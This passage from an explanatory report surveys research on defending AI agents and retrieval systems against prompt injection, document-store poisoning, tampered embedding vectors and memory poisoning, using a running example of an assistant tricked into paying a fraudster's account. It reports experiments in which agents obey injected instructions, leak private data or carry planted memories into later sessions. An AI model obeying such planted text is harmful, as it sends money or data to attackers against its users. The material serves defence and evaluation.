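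The rankings against other defences are less reliable, because Li and colleagues had to set up those systems themselves. Their version of Progent let through up to 69% of attacks on AgentDojo with gpt-5.6-luna, compared with 1.0% in Progent's own paper. On WASP, a set of web tasks, their version of FIDES completed no tasks with Qwen and let through 40.5% of one kind of attack, more than the undefended agent did. A policy system consists largely of its labels and rules, so new rules for new tools in effect make it a different defence. Firms that install somebody else's system and have to write the rules themselves may see similarly poor results.

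Another experiment switched PACE's parts on and off over 1,167 cases with the Qwen model. The effect check provided most of the security. On AgentDojo, the effect check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, with 64.6% utility. The full system also reduced it to zero, with 67.2% utility. The full system was never safer than the best simpler combination. If the cut adds protection beyond the other parts, these tests were too easy to show it.

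### Attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo's attacks predate most of the defences now tested on it, and Narisetty and colleagues argue that this makes the reported results premature. Twelve model-side defences also did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

With a policy check such as Progent, an attacker who fools the model still needs a harmful action that the rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attacks, so it was probably a weak attack. They used only one handwritten template and describe their result as a single small data point.

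Li and colleagues searched harder for successful attacks by having a model repeatedly rewrite the injected text for 30 pairs of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo. The model used the agent's tool calls and PACE's refusals as feedback, and each search stopped at the first success or after 50 attempts. The attacker succeeded in 21 of the 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With a sample of 30, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

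The user's request did not authorise any of the 30 goals, which is the case where an authority check should be strongest. An audit of all 629 pairs in the benchmark found that 254 of the attack goals (40%) passed PACE's authority test, including 84 of 144 in banking. The search left out the pairs that passed and the whole banking environment, so nobody knows how PACE would fare against a patient attacker who wants the agent to misuse a power it legitimately has. The fraud against the purchasing firm is an attack of this kind.

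### Models without a policy check

The need for policy checks depends partly on how often models obey injected instructions, and the rates that laboratories publish vary widely with the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reports that none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards.

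Some later results are better. A VentureBeat article reports that the rate for Anthropic's browser agent was 31% before safeguards and fell to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards on. The lowest rate without safeguards in that comparison was 5.9%, for Mythos Preview, which was not yet on sale. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, achieved the best result to that date on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

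OpenAI has disclosed less. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 safety report gave only one figure on prompt injection, a robustness score for known attacks that fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed against attacks made directly through the chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

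These results depend on the test setup as well as the model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, undefended gpt-5.6-luna carried out every attack of one type on AgentDojo, but fewer than 5% of those on WASP. A firm that wants to know how often its assistant would follow an attacker's instructions has to test it with the firm's own tools and with as many attempts as an attacker could make.

Even a model that never obeyed injected instructions could still leak data to someone who asked for it cleverly. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants that were instructed, in elaborate prompts, to get consent before sharing private information. In one attack, an outsider invited the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. The assistant treated this as ordinary teamwork, so it never began the consent procedure, and 52.2% of the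 private items leaked. In another, the outsider asked the assistant to clean up a list of real and invented records, and could tell which were real from the entries it declined to delete.

Shim and colleagues then added a program, separate from the model, that checks every attempt to write or share data, using labels that record whose data it is. Leakage in the shared-document attack fell to 0.5%. The assistant completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence. One step still relies on a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record in paraphrase. That model doesn't see the outsider's conversation, so it is harder for the outsider to manipulate.

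### Policies, refusals and delay

In most of these experiments, the people who built the defence also wrote its rules. Li and colleagues wrote policies for each benchmark from its public interfaces and task formats, adjusted them in development tests and froze them before the final runs. That is a fair way to run a test, but a firm would have to do the same work for its own software, including listing what each tool can do, which fields outsiders can write to and how much authority a given request carries. PACE can verify that such a declaration exists, but not that it is true.

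Rules that are slightly too strict quickly make an agent useless. On MCPTox, which tests agents with poisoned tool descriptions, PACE's effect check alone raised the refusal rate from 42.2% to 99.3%. The full system's refusal rate was only 2.3%, mainly because one component adjusts how PACE handles calls at execution. The full system lowered utility by less than three points on the whole AgentDyn benchmark, but halved it, from 66.7% to 33.3%, on the selected tasks. Li and colleagues note that the selection had a different mix of tasks. An average over a large benchmark can evidently hide large losses on some kinds of tasks.

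The researchers measured delay less carefully than refusals. Li and colleagues recorded how long PACE's checks took but published no summary. FIDES needs additional model calls whenever it consults the quarantined model, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to make it fast. Checking a plain call against a list of rules should take very little time, but designs that restructure the agent can require much more computation. Narisetty and colleagues list CaMeL, one such design, as using about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

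Waiting for a person to give approval can take far longer than any of this. On AgentDojo, 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a small burden. It might be small when an employee is at their desk, but if the purchasing assistant runs its payments on a Friday night, the invoice has to wait until someone at the firm is there to approve it.

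## Experiments on whether retrieved sources explain an answer

The label checks on the Friday payment depended on a program that moved the account number and could log each step. When a model reads several passages and writes an answer in its own words, an ordinary log does not show which passage it used. Products usually address this with citations. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer retrieval with citations, but that the model generates the citations and none of the four offers cryptographic provenance for the document store.

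A log records whether the program fetched a cited passage, and a reader can compare the passage with the claim to see whether it supports the claim. Neither check can establish whether the claim came from the passage, because the model may have produced it from its parametric knowledge. Wang and colleagues call these three relations Use, Support and Derive, among the nine they define. Whether the claim came from the passage matters to whoever maintains the store, since correcting a passage won't correct an answer that came from parametric knowledge.

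One way to test whether a passage influenced an answer is to remove it and ask the question again. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that can do this for each retrieved passage and that scores answers and citations separately. On 7,405 questions that draw on more than one document, 53.5% of its answers were correct, while its citations scored 71.6% against the benchmark's list of supporting documents. Good citations therefore often accompanied wrong answers. With ten passages, the removal test takes about eleven runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi used it only on individual examples. In one example, removing a cited passage had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited passages changed the output. The count of seven is weak evidence because the system sets its threshold so that about half of the passages count as influential.

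### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a fact in the retrieved passages instead of removing a passage. They chose questions for which the model's answer and the passages shared a number, usually a year. They then replaced that number throughout the passages, including the titles, with a false one and asked the questions again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original, which no longer appeared in any passage.

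For example, one question was about an actor in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The researchers changed the film's year from 1977 to 1952 in the passages, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. On another question, the same model followed an edited passage and dated the first iPhone to 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

The table shows the results on the main question set. The last two columns give the share of answers with at least one citation.

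| Model (parameters) | Answers from memory | Cited, from memory | Cited, from passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, though the differences among the three largest are within the margin of error. The Llama model did so more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so size is not the only cause. The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so the presence of a citation doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

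Abbas and colleagues then tried the standard automatic check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim. They measured how often this check ranked an answer from memory as less supported than an answer from the passages. Guessing would score 50%, and the check scored between 45% and 55% on the six models. Three other checking models did about as badly.

The researchers argue that the failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. In normal use, the cited passage usually does contain the remembered year, so even a perfect support checker has to accept the citation.

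However, the experiment doesn't demonstrate this directly. The researchers had removed the true year from every passage, so each answer from memory conflicted with the passages it cited, and a good checker should have detected the conflict. Instead, on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the checker gave answers from memory a higher average support score, 0.33 against 0.21. Checkers of this kind seem to respond to shared wording and miss a single changed value. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) found the same weakness when they used one to screen updates to a document collection. It rated a near-copy with one altered fact as agreeing with the original. A better checker could fix this weakness but not the structural problem.

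In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) identified the internal components that determine whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds a citation. They found that the decision relies heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appears in the answer and the passage.

The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. When they changed it by two to five years, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models answered from memory 4.6% and 8.5% of the time. When they changed it by 120 to 200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an impossible date is good judgement, so the smaller changes give a fairer estimate. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false date but added that the source looked wrong, which the researchers counted as using the passage.

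The substitution test covers only answers that share a number with the passages, and about a fifth of those gave no clear result. All six models are small, open and well behind current ones. The test needs only a model's answers, so others could run it on commercial models.

Flagging answers from memory in a working product is harder. The most informative signal was how much the passages changed the model's prediction of the disputed number, but at best only 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. The signal mainly shows what the model already knows. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases.

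### How few false documents change an answer

In the clear cases, the six models followed the edited passages between 84% and 99% of the time. GPT-3 relied on retrieved text in a similar way in the tests by Mallen and colleagues. Anyone who can add text to a document store can exploit this reliance.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how a single document can affect a model's answers. For each of 921 questions, Korn added one false document to a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5-mini answer through four retrieval systems. The ordinary system reads the ten best-matching passages once. An agent can search any number of times. A debate system gives each of the ten passages to a separate model and has the models argue. A recursive system writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages.

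Korn compared a document engineered for the attack with a plainly written false passage. The table gives the share of questions on which the system adopted the false answer, among those it answered correctly without an attack. The last column is further limited to questions for which the system retrieved the false passage.

| System | Engineered document | Plain false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.9% | 49.3% |
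| Agent | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Debate | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Recursive | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The same model was more than three times as likely to accept the engineered falsehood in the ordinary system as in the recursive one. Korn can't determine how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from having far more honest passages to compare with the false one. The debate system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, so it is less useful than its row suggests.

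The plain passage is a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary mistake, such as an outdated price list. The three systems that start from ten passages retrieved it for only about 61.5% of questions, but when the ordinary system retrieved it, the model answered incorrectly about half the time.

More planted passages raise the rate further. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model five passages per question. With one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses on one question set and 64 of 100 on another. With five, it appeared in 96 and 92. But in 187 of those 188 responses, one planted passage alone was enough to reproduce the attacker's answer.

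These counts include responses that mention the attacker's answer only to reject it. When another model judged whether each response endorsed that answer, the count of 60 fell to 35.

Small stores are especially vulnerable to false entries, because each entry competes with few others for retrieval. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports that one false rule, making up 1.6% of a store, reached the model's input for about 85% of prompts. That figure measures retrieval, and the model may still have answered some of those prompts correctly.

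### Signed and approved sources

A store can refuse documents from unknown sources. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), a publisher bundles documents for an offline device, lists a hash of each file and signs the list. The device checks the signature and the hashes before it loads the bundle.

The researchers tried nine kinds of invalid bundle. The signature and hashes stopped three, including one with an altered passage, but missed others, such as an old bundle, an expired one and one signed with a withdrawn key. Adding checks on version numbers, expiry dates, withdrawn keys and compatibility stopped all nine, and the whole procedure took less than five milliseconds.

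They then put false passages into a bundle and signed it with the publisher's real key. The bundle passed every check. The model had answered 30 test questions correctly before the attack, and it answered none of them correctly afterward. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. Checking the answers against the passages rejected only one of the 14 planted answers, because the false passages supported them. The attack was heavy, adding 150 passages to a collection of 950, but more signatures would not have stopped it.

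A signature can also cover text and vectors that don't match. Bundles often include ready-made vectors for the retriever, because computing them on a small device is slow. *Signed but Steerable*, by the same researchers, considers a publisher who ships honest text with misleading vectors. A device can recompute the vectors and compare them with the shipped ones, but it has to allow some tolerance because different hardware gives slightly different results.

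They worked out how much a tolerance gives away. Let θ₁ be the angle between the question's vector and that of the correct passage, and θ₂ the angle to the nearest other passage. A smaller angle means a better match. If the device accepts vectors that are off by up to α degrees, an attacker can move the other passage into first place whenever

θ₂ − θ₁ < α

Suppose the correct passage's vector is 40 degrees from the question's and a second passage's vector is 45 degrees from it. With a tolerance of 8 degrees, an attacker can turn the second vector to within 37 degrees of the question's, which ranks that passage ahead of the correct one. Gaps this small are common. On one standard question set, a tolerance of about 8 degrees exposed 75% of questions to this attack, and about 2.6 degrees exposed 25%.

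In a test on a small computer, an attack within a tolerance of 25 degrees cut correct answers from 75% to 39%. The same attack within 2.6 degrees cut them only to 74%. The device can avoid the problem by storing the vectors it computes from the text and discarding the publisher's. A firm that computes all its vectors itself doesn't have this problem.

An allow-list is a simpler version of the same idea, in which the store accepts documents only from named sources. *TrustRAG* (2026) describes a blockchain system that ranks documents by the credibility of their source as well as their relevance, and returns a certificate that anyone can check. The certificate can show that the system applied its scores correctly, but a credible source can still be wrong. *Beyond the Document* (2026) notes the same limit for signatures, which authenticate a statement without making it true.

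### Outvoting false passages

Another approach assumes that some passages will be false and limits how much each can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone. A program counts how many of these answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. If each passage forms its own group, a false passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, however persuasive it is.

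This limit makes it possible to prove that some answers would stay correct even under attacks that nobody has tried. For each test question, the researchers calculated whether an attacker who could write any text in a fixed number of passages could make the final answer wrong. On one question set, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and the researchers could certify that 38% would stay correct under any such attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no certified answers. RobustRAG also cut the success rates of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

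The evaluation mostly assumes one bad passage in ten, and the method needs useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. The calculation also compares the worst possible response with a known correct answer, so the 38% describes performance on a test set. The firm couldn't obtain the same certificate for a question whose answer it doesn't know.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the original text. The system also answers from each document separately, then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The model then writes its final answer from the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. In the paper's example, documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 5, so the system picks 1, 2 and 3.

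If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, this removes every malicious document as long as fewer than half of the documents are malicious. For an imperfect checker, the theorem covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents. If the checker is accurate enough, the chance that a malicious document gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With ten documents, eight of them honest, the checker must find a false contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The paper's checker scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those tests measure a different task, but they suggest the condition is hard to meet.

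*PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies a looser guarantee, an upper limit on how far bad passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text. It reports attack success as low as 1%. This kind of limit suits general questions better than payments, because changing one digit of an account number barely changes the meaning of the text but can send money to the wrong account.

Dahal and Xiong tested two defences on the same retrieved passages. One was an adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword vote. The other was TrustRAG, a filter that removes suspicious passages and has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge. It is unrelated to the blockchain system of the same name. The table shows how often the model endorsed the attacker's answer, counting only questions with a clear verdict for both defences.

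| Question set | Planted passages per question | Keyword vote | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 38% | 11% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 71% | 10% |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 23% | 9% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 57% | 3% |

With no defence and one planted passage, the model endorsed the attacker's answer to 35% of all questions in HotpotQA and 42% in Natural Questions. The keyword vote therefore helped on Natural Questions but apparently not on HotpotQA. Answering from each passage alone may work badly on HotpotQA because its questions often need facts from two documents. With five planted passages and only five places to fill, the planted passages can easily outnumber the genuine ones and win the vote.

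The filter did much better, but this may be because its answers were vague. On 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, the judging model couldn't classify 147 of the filter's answers as correct or incorrect. Simply warning the model about unreliable evidence made matters worse, raising endorsement on HotpotQA from 35% to 61%.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for odd patterns in how well the passages match the question. With one planted passage, two of these detectors stopped 59 of the 60 HotpotQA responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five, they stopped none of 96 such responses. A single planted passage stands out from the genuine ones, but five can fill the whole list, which leaves no genuine passages to compare them with.

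### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

When a defence fails, the firm needs to find the document responsible. Removing passages and asking the question again works well for planted falsehoods. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, the attack changed 90 answers to the ones the attacker wanted. When Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passages, 87 of them changed back.

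The same method did poorly in *Cited but Unused*, where Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite, a published tool that removes random combinations of text and estimates how much each part contributed to the answer. It did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. Several passages often contain the same true fact, and the model may know it too, so removing one passage changes little. A planted falsehood usually appears in only one passage and isn't something the model already knows. Tracing is therefore most reliable when an answer is wrong because of something found in only one document.

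Some false answers depend on a genuine document as well as a malicious one. Dahal and Xiong wrote passages meant to mislead the model only when combined with a genuine document, and tested them on 311 questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 27 responses, but only seven of these depended on both documents. Removing either document would have fixed those seven answers, so an investigator relying on removal alone could blame the genuine one.

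Newer tools narrow the search further. Given a question and its wrong answer, *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) finds the passage responsible, then the exact characters within it, without access to the model's weights. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) looks for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer when the model reads only those sentences, and where removing any sentence changes the answer. An auditor could then read a few sentences instead of a whole document. According to Dahal and Xiong, *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) assigns responsibility to texts in the store, and *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) detects poisoning by measuring each token's influence.

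Tracing back from a wrong answer can begin only after someone notices that the answer is wrong. The purchasing firm may not notice until the supplier complains about the missing money.

### A genuine email with a false number

Suppose the fraudster stole the supplier's password and sent Monday's email from the supplier's own mailbox. The email has a valid signature, and the supplier is on the firm's allow-list. The log shows that the assistant fetched the email, and the account number in the note matches it exactly. If the firm changed the number in the email and reran Monday's session, the number in the note would probably change too. The provenance is complete and correct, but the firm still pays the wrong account.

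Comparing documents might catch the fraud. If the mailbox holds six older invoices with the real account number, an assistant that read them and the fraudulent email separately, then chose the most common number, would choose the real one. But if the supplier had actually changed banks, the same method would reject the first email about the change, and the assistant would keep paying a closed account. Preferring the newest message would fix that, but the assistant would then accept the fraudulent email.

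The firm could use the disagreement as a reason to stop and have a clerk confirm the number by telephone. This works only if the assistant retrieves the older invoices. A new supplier has no older invoices, so the firm would have to make the call before the first payment.

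## Experiments on memory and on messages between agents

On Monday, the purchasing assistant still had the fraudulent email and could compare it with older invoices. In later sessions it has only what it saved. Suppose it condenses its notes on Wednesday into one page about the firm's suppliers, and on Friday it loads that page instead of Monday's note. The assistant wrote the whole page, which lists an account number beside the supplier's name but doesn't mention the email.

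### How a stranger's claim becomes the agent's own

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In their example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever the agent sets up monitors. The model that writes the agent's memories records this as the user's own workflow, so in a later task the instruction seems to have the user's authority. A filter for suspicious wording may find nothing, because the rewriting can remove that wording as well as the record of where the instruction came from.

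Summaries can also drop conditions. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a supplier's PDF with payment instructions valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the instructions without the expiry date, it will send payment for a July invoice to an obsolete account.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two more ways to poison an agent's memory. A trusted tool can return text that a stranger wrote, as when the firm's accounting program displays a comment field that a supplier filled in. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies appear to confirm one another.

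### How often a planted memory changes later work

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added an attacker's instruction to one tool result in an agent's first session. The agent then carried out ordinary AgentDojo tasks in a series of new sessions. The attacker did nothing more, so the instruction could affect later sessions only through memory. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with one of five memory systems.

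In the table, "saved" is the share of runs in which at least part of the instruction entered memory. "Retrieved" is the share of later tasks in which the memory system returned it, and "followed" is the share in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For the last column, another model revised the instruction to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved | Followed | Followed, revised attack |
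|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora (facts linked to past episodes) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the systems saved the instruction almost every time, so the differences between them came mostly from retrieval. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only related facts, without the instruction.

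A test that stops after the first session can miss most of the harm. With the revised attack and Graphiti, the agent followed the instruction immediately in 4.3% of runs and in at least one later task in 30.1%.

Longer runs of up to 60 sessions mixed different kinds of work. More than 30 sessions after the attack, Letta's rate was still about 15%, probably because it feeds a core memory into every session. The other systems' rates fell with time. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's rate dropped to zero and the others' to between 1.5% and 5.3% of later tasks. But with Memora, the agent still followed the instruction at least once in 45.2% of those runs, so a low rate per task can matter to a firm that uses its agent every day.

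Chen and colleagues found higher rates in tests of 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. On average, the planted content entered memory in 84.2% of cases, and the agent later retrieved it in 76.1%, acted on it in 53.7% and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. Each later task dealt with the same subject as the planted memory, which made retrieval likely. The figures therefore apply when a relevant task comes up and don't measure how often that happens.

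The model also affects whether an attack gets into memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 false memories about the agent's actions. A model that rarely saves such text gives protection, but the other figures suggest that firms shouldn't count on every model doing so. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover memory poisoning.

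### MemLineage

A signature on each memory shows who wrote it, but the assistant really did write Wednesday's page. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, therefore also record which earlier entries each memory came from. Their program works as follows:

1. When the agent saves an entry, the program records the writer and the earlier entries that were in the model's input. It calls these entries parents and gives each a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new text.
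2. It signs the record and adds a hash of it to a tamper-evident log.
3. It gives the new entry a trust label based on the labels of its parents.
4. When the agent retrieves the entry, the program checks the signature and the log, then attaches the label.
5. Before a sensitive tool call, it checks the labels on the memories that supplied the call's arguments. It can block the call, ask the user, or replace an untrusted value with one from a trusted source.

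Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. If p is a parent of the new entry c, and w(p, c) is its weight, the rule for step 3 is

label(c) = max label(p), over all parents with w(p, c) > τ

A parent counts only if the weight of its link is above the threshold τ. An external label at the start of a chain of summaries reaches the end if every link in the chain has a weight above τ.

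Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage with a scripted agent that always obeyed the planted text. Signatures alone stopped entries from an unregistered writer, but not poisoned entries saved under the agent's own key or text that the agent had rewritten. MemLineage stopped all three. The test shows that the program applies its rule correctly, but not how often it would protect a real agent.

The live-model tests of MemLineage were small. In one, gpt-5.3-codex summarised an untrusted document in one session and used the summary in the next. It made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. Another test used six AgentDojo banking cases to attack an agent that had been told to trust workflow records in tool output. All six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none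 with it.

In the banking test, the agent completed two of six tasks when MemLineage only blocked calls, and four when it could replace a bad recipient or amount with a trusted one. The researchers took the trusted values from the benchmark's answers, but a firm would need a reliable supplier record to provide them.

The checks are fast. Saving an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds. Scoring the parents can take longer, because one of the methods uses a second model to estimate their influence each time the agent saves an entry.

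### Where lineage can break

The second model's scores are also a weak point. Ouyang and Hou considered a judge that becomes less certain with each summary, so that the weight at step k is

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22, so with the threshold τ set at 0.3, the external label remains through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. If no parent's weight exceeds τ, MemLineage labels the entry trusted by default, and the harmful call goes through.

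An attacker can get the same result by surrounding the malicious text with trusted material until its measured influence is small. The label also disappears if the program fails to record the parent. Stricter settings blocked the sensitive call in each of these cases, but one setting also blocked legitimate reminders that had no recorded parent.

Louck argues that lineage is unreliable whenever an attacker can influence the links. In tests on eight models, existing defences, including one modelled on MemLineage, let through up to 68% of attacks that disguised the source. Louck's design permanently records a text's origin when the text is saved and passes that origin to everything derived from it, without estimating influence. An untrusted value can support an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

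No attack succeeded against this design in Louck's tests. A program also checked all 3,270 states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation. Both results assume that the labels are correct when the text is saved. MemLineage's simplest setting, which gives every parent a weight of 1, follows much the same principle and avoids the fading scores.

### A firewall for memory

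Xu and colleagues track the authority behind individual claims, such as an account number, instead of whole entries. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall gives each source one of six ranks:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system

The platform assigns the rank from the channel the text came through and stores it where the model cannot write. A memory that contains the words "confirmed by the user" gains no authority from them. If a claim q in a memory rests on several sources oᵢ, its rank can be no higher than that of the least trusted:

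rank(q) ≤ min rank(oᵢ)

Before a tool call, the firewall finds the memories that led to it, either from identifiers in the call or by matching its arguments, such as accounts, web addresses and file names. If several memories match, it uses the lowest rank. If it can't find a clear match, it treats every retrieved memory as a possible source.

It then compares that rank with the risk of the action. External text is enough for reading or searching, but opening a saved workflow requires user history. Payments, emails, deletions and password changes require a recorded confirmation from the user for the same target and kind of action. For example, a clerk who confirms one supplier's account does not authorize payments to another.

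Xu and colleagues compared the firewall with several simpler defences on 726 cases made from AgentDojo runs, with 20 irrelevant memories added to each.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for risky words | 51.8% | 77.3% |
| Guessing the source from the text, strict | 0% | 0% |
| Guessing the source from the text, permissive | 98.4% | 97.9% |
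| Memory firewall | 0% | 99.0% |

The firewall's results are less impressive than they look, because every legitimate action came with a confirmation record and no attack did. A program that checks for such a record should separate them almost perfectly. The failures of the other defences are more informative, because they show how little the saved text reveals about its source. Attack success can also be low when most memories misattribute their content. In a separate test with memories written by a small Qwen model, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence, but 99.0% of the memories presented external content as something more authoritative.

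The firewall added about 0.15 milliseconds per case in a small trial with a real memory store. With 20% of the source records removed, no attack succeeded, but the firewall allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. Completion fell from 99.0% to 79.4% when the agent retrieved ten memories instead of twenty, because the search sometimes missed the confirmation.

False records are more dangerous than missing ones. When the researchers forged confirmations in 10% of cases, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% succeeded. They did not compare the firewall with FIDES, CaMeL or Progent.

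### The account number from Monday to Friday

The purchasing assistant saves the false number on Monday, summarises its notes on Wednesday and requests the payment on Friday. The table shows what happens to the number at each step, assuming the programs record its source correctly.

| Day | No lineage | MemLineage | Memory firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: save the number | Assistant's note | External | External |
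| Wednesday: summarise the notes | Assistant's summary | External, inherited from Monday | This number stays external |
| Friday: request 4,200 euros | The fraudster is paid | Payment blocked, or trusted number substituted | Payment blocked until a user confirms the account |

MemLineage could still fail on Wednesday. If the summary covers thirty suppliers, a second model may estimate that Monday's note had little influence on it and give the note a weight of 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, MemLineage then trusts the summary, and the fraudster gets the money. Giving every note a weight of 1 prevents this, but it makes the whole summary untrusted, which may also stop payments to the other twenty-nine suppliers.

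The firewall avoids that problem if the platform records a source for each number. It still requires confirmation for every supplier the firm wants to pay, including those whose numbers have been in its memory for years. Like any approval, the confirmation protects the firm only if the clerk checks the number against a source the fraudster could not change.

### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Splitting the work among several agents creates another point where the system can lose track of where text came from. The firm might have one agent read emails, another make payments, and a third, the orchestrator, assign tasks to them. The payment agent treats a message from the orchestrator as an instruction from its user, even if part of the message came from a stranger's email.

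Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents that each used CaMeL. CaMeL separates planning from reading much as FIDES does, but its planning model writes a whole program before any tool runs, and CaMeL tracks data through that program. An email can change the data in the program, but it can't add a tool call because the program is already written.

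The researchers asked their system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database said to email the data to an outside address as well:

1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planning model never saw them, so its program did not change.
2. The orchestrator had a summary made, again without its planning model seeing the text.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a message to the notification agent.
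4. The notification agent's planning model read the whole message as its user's request, and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and the email.

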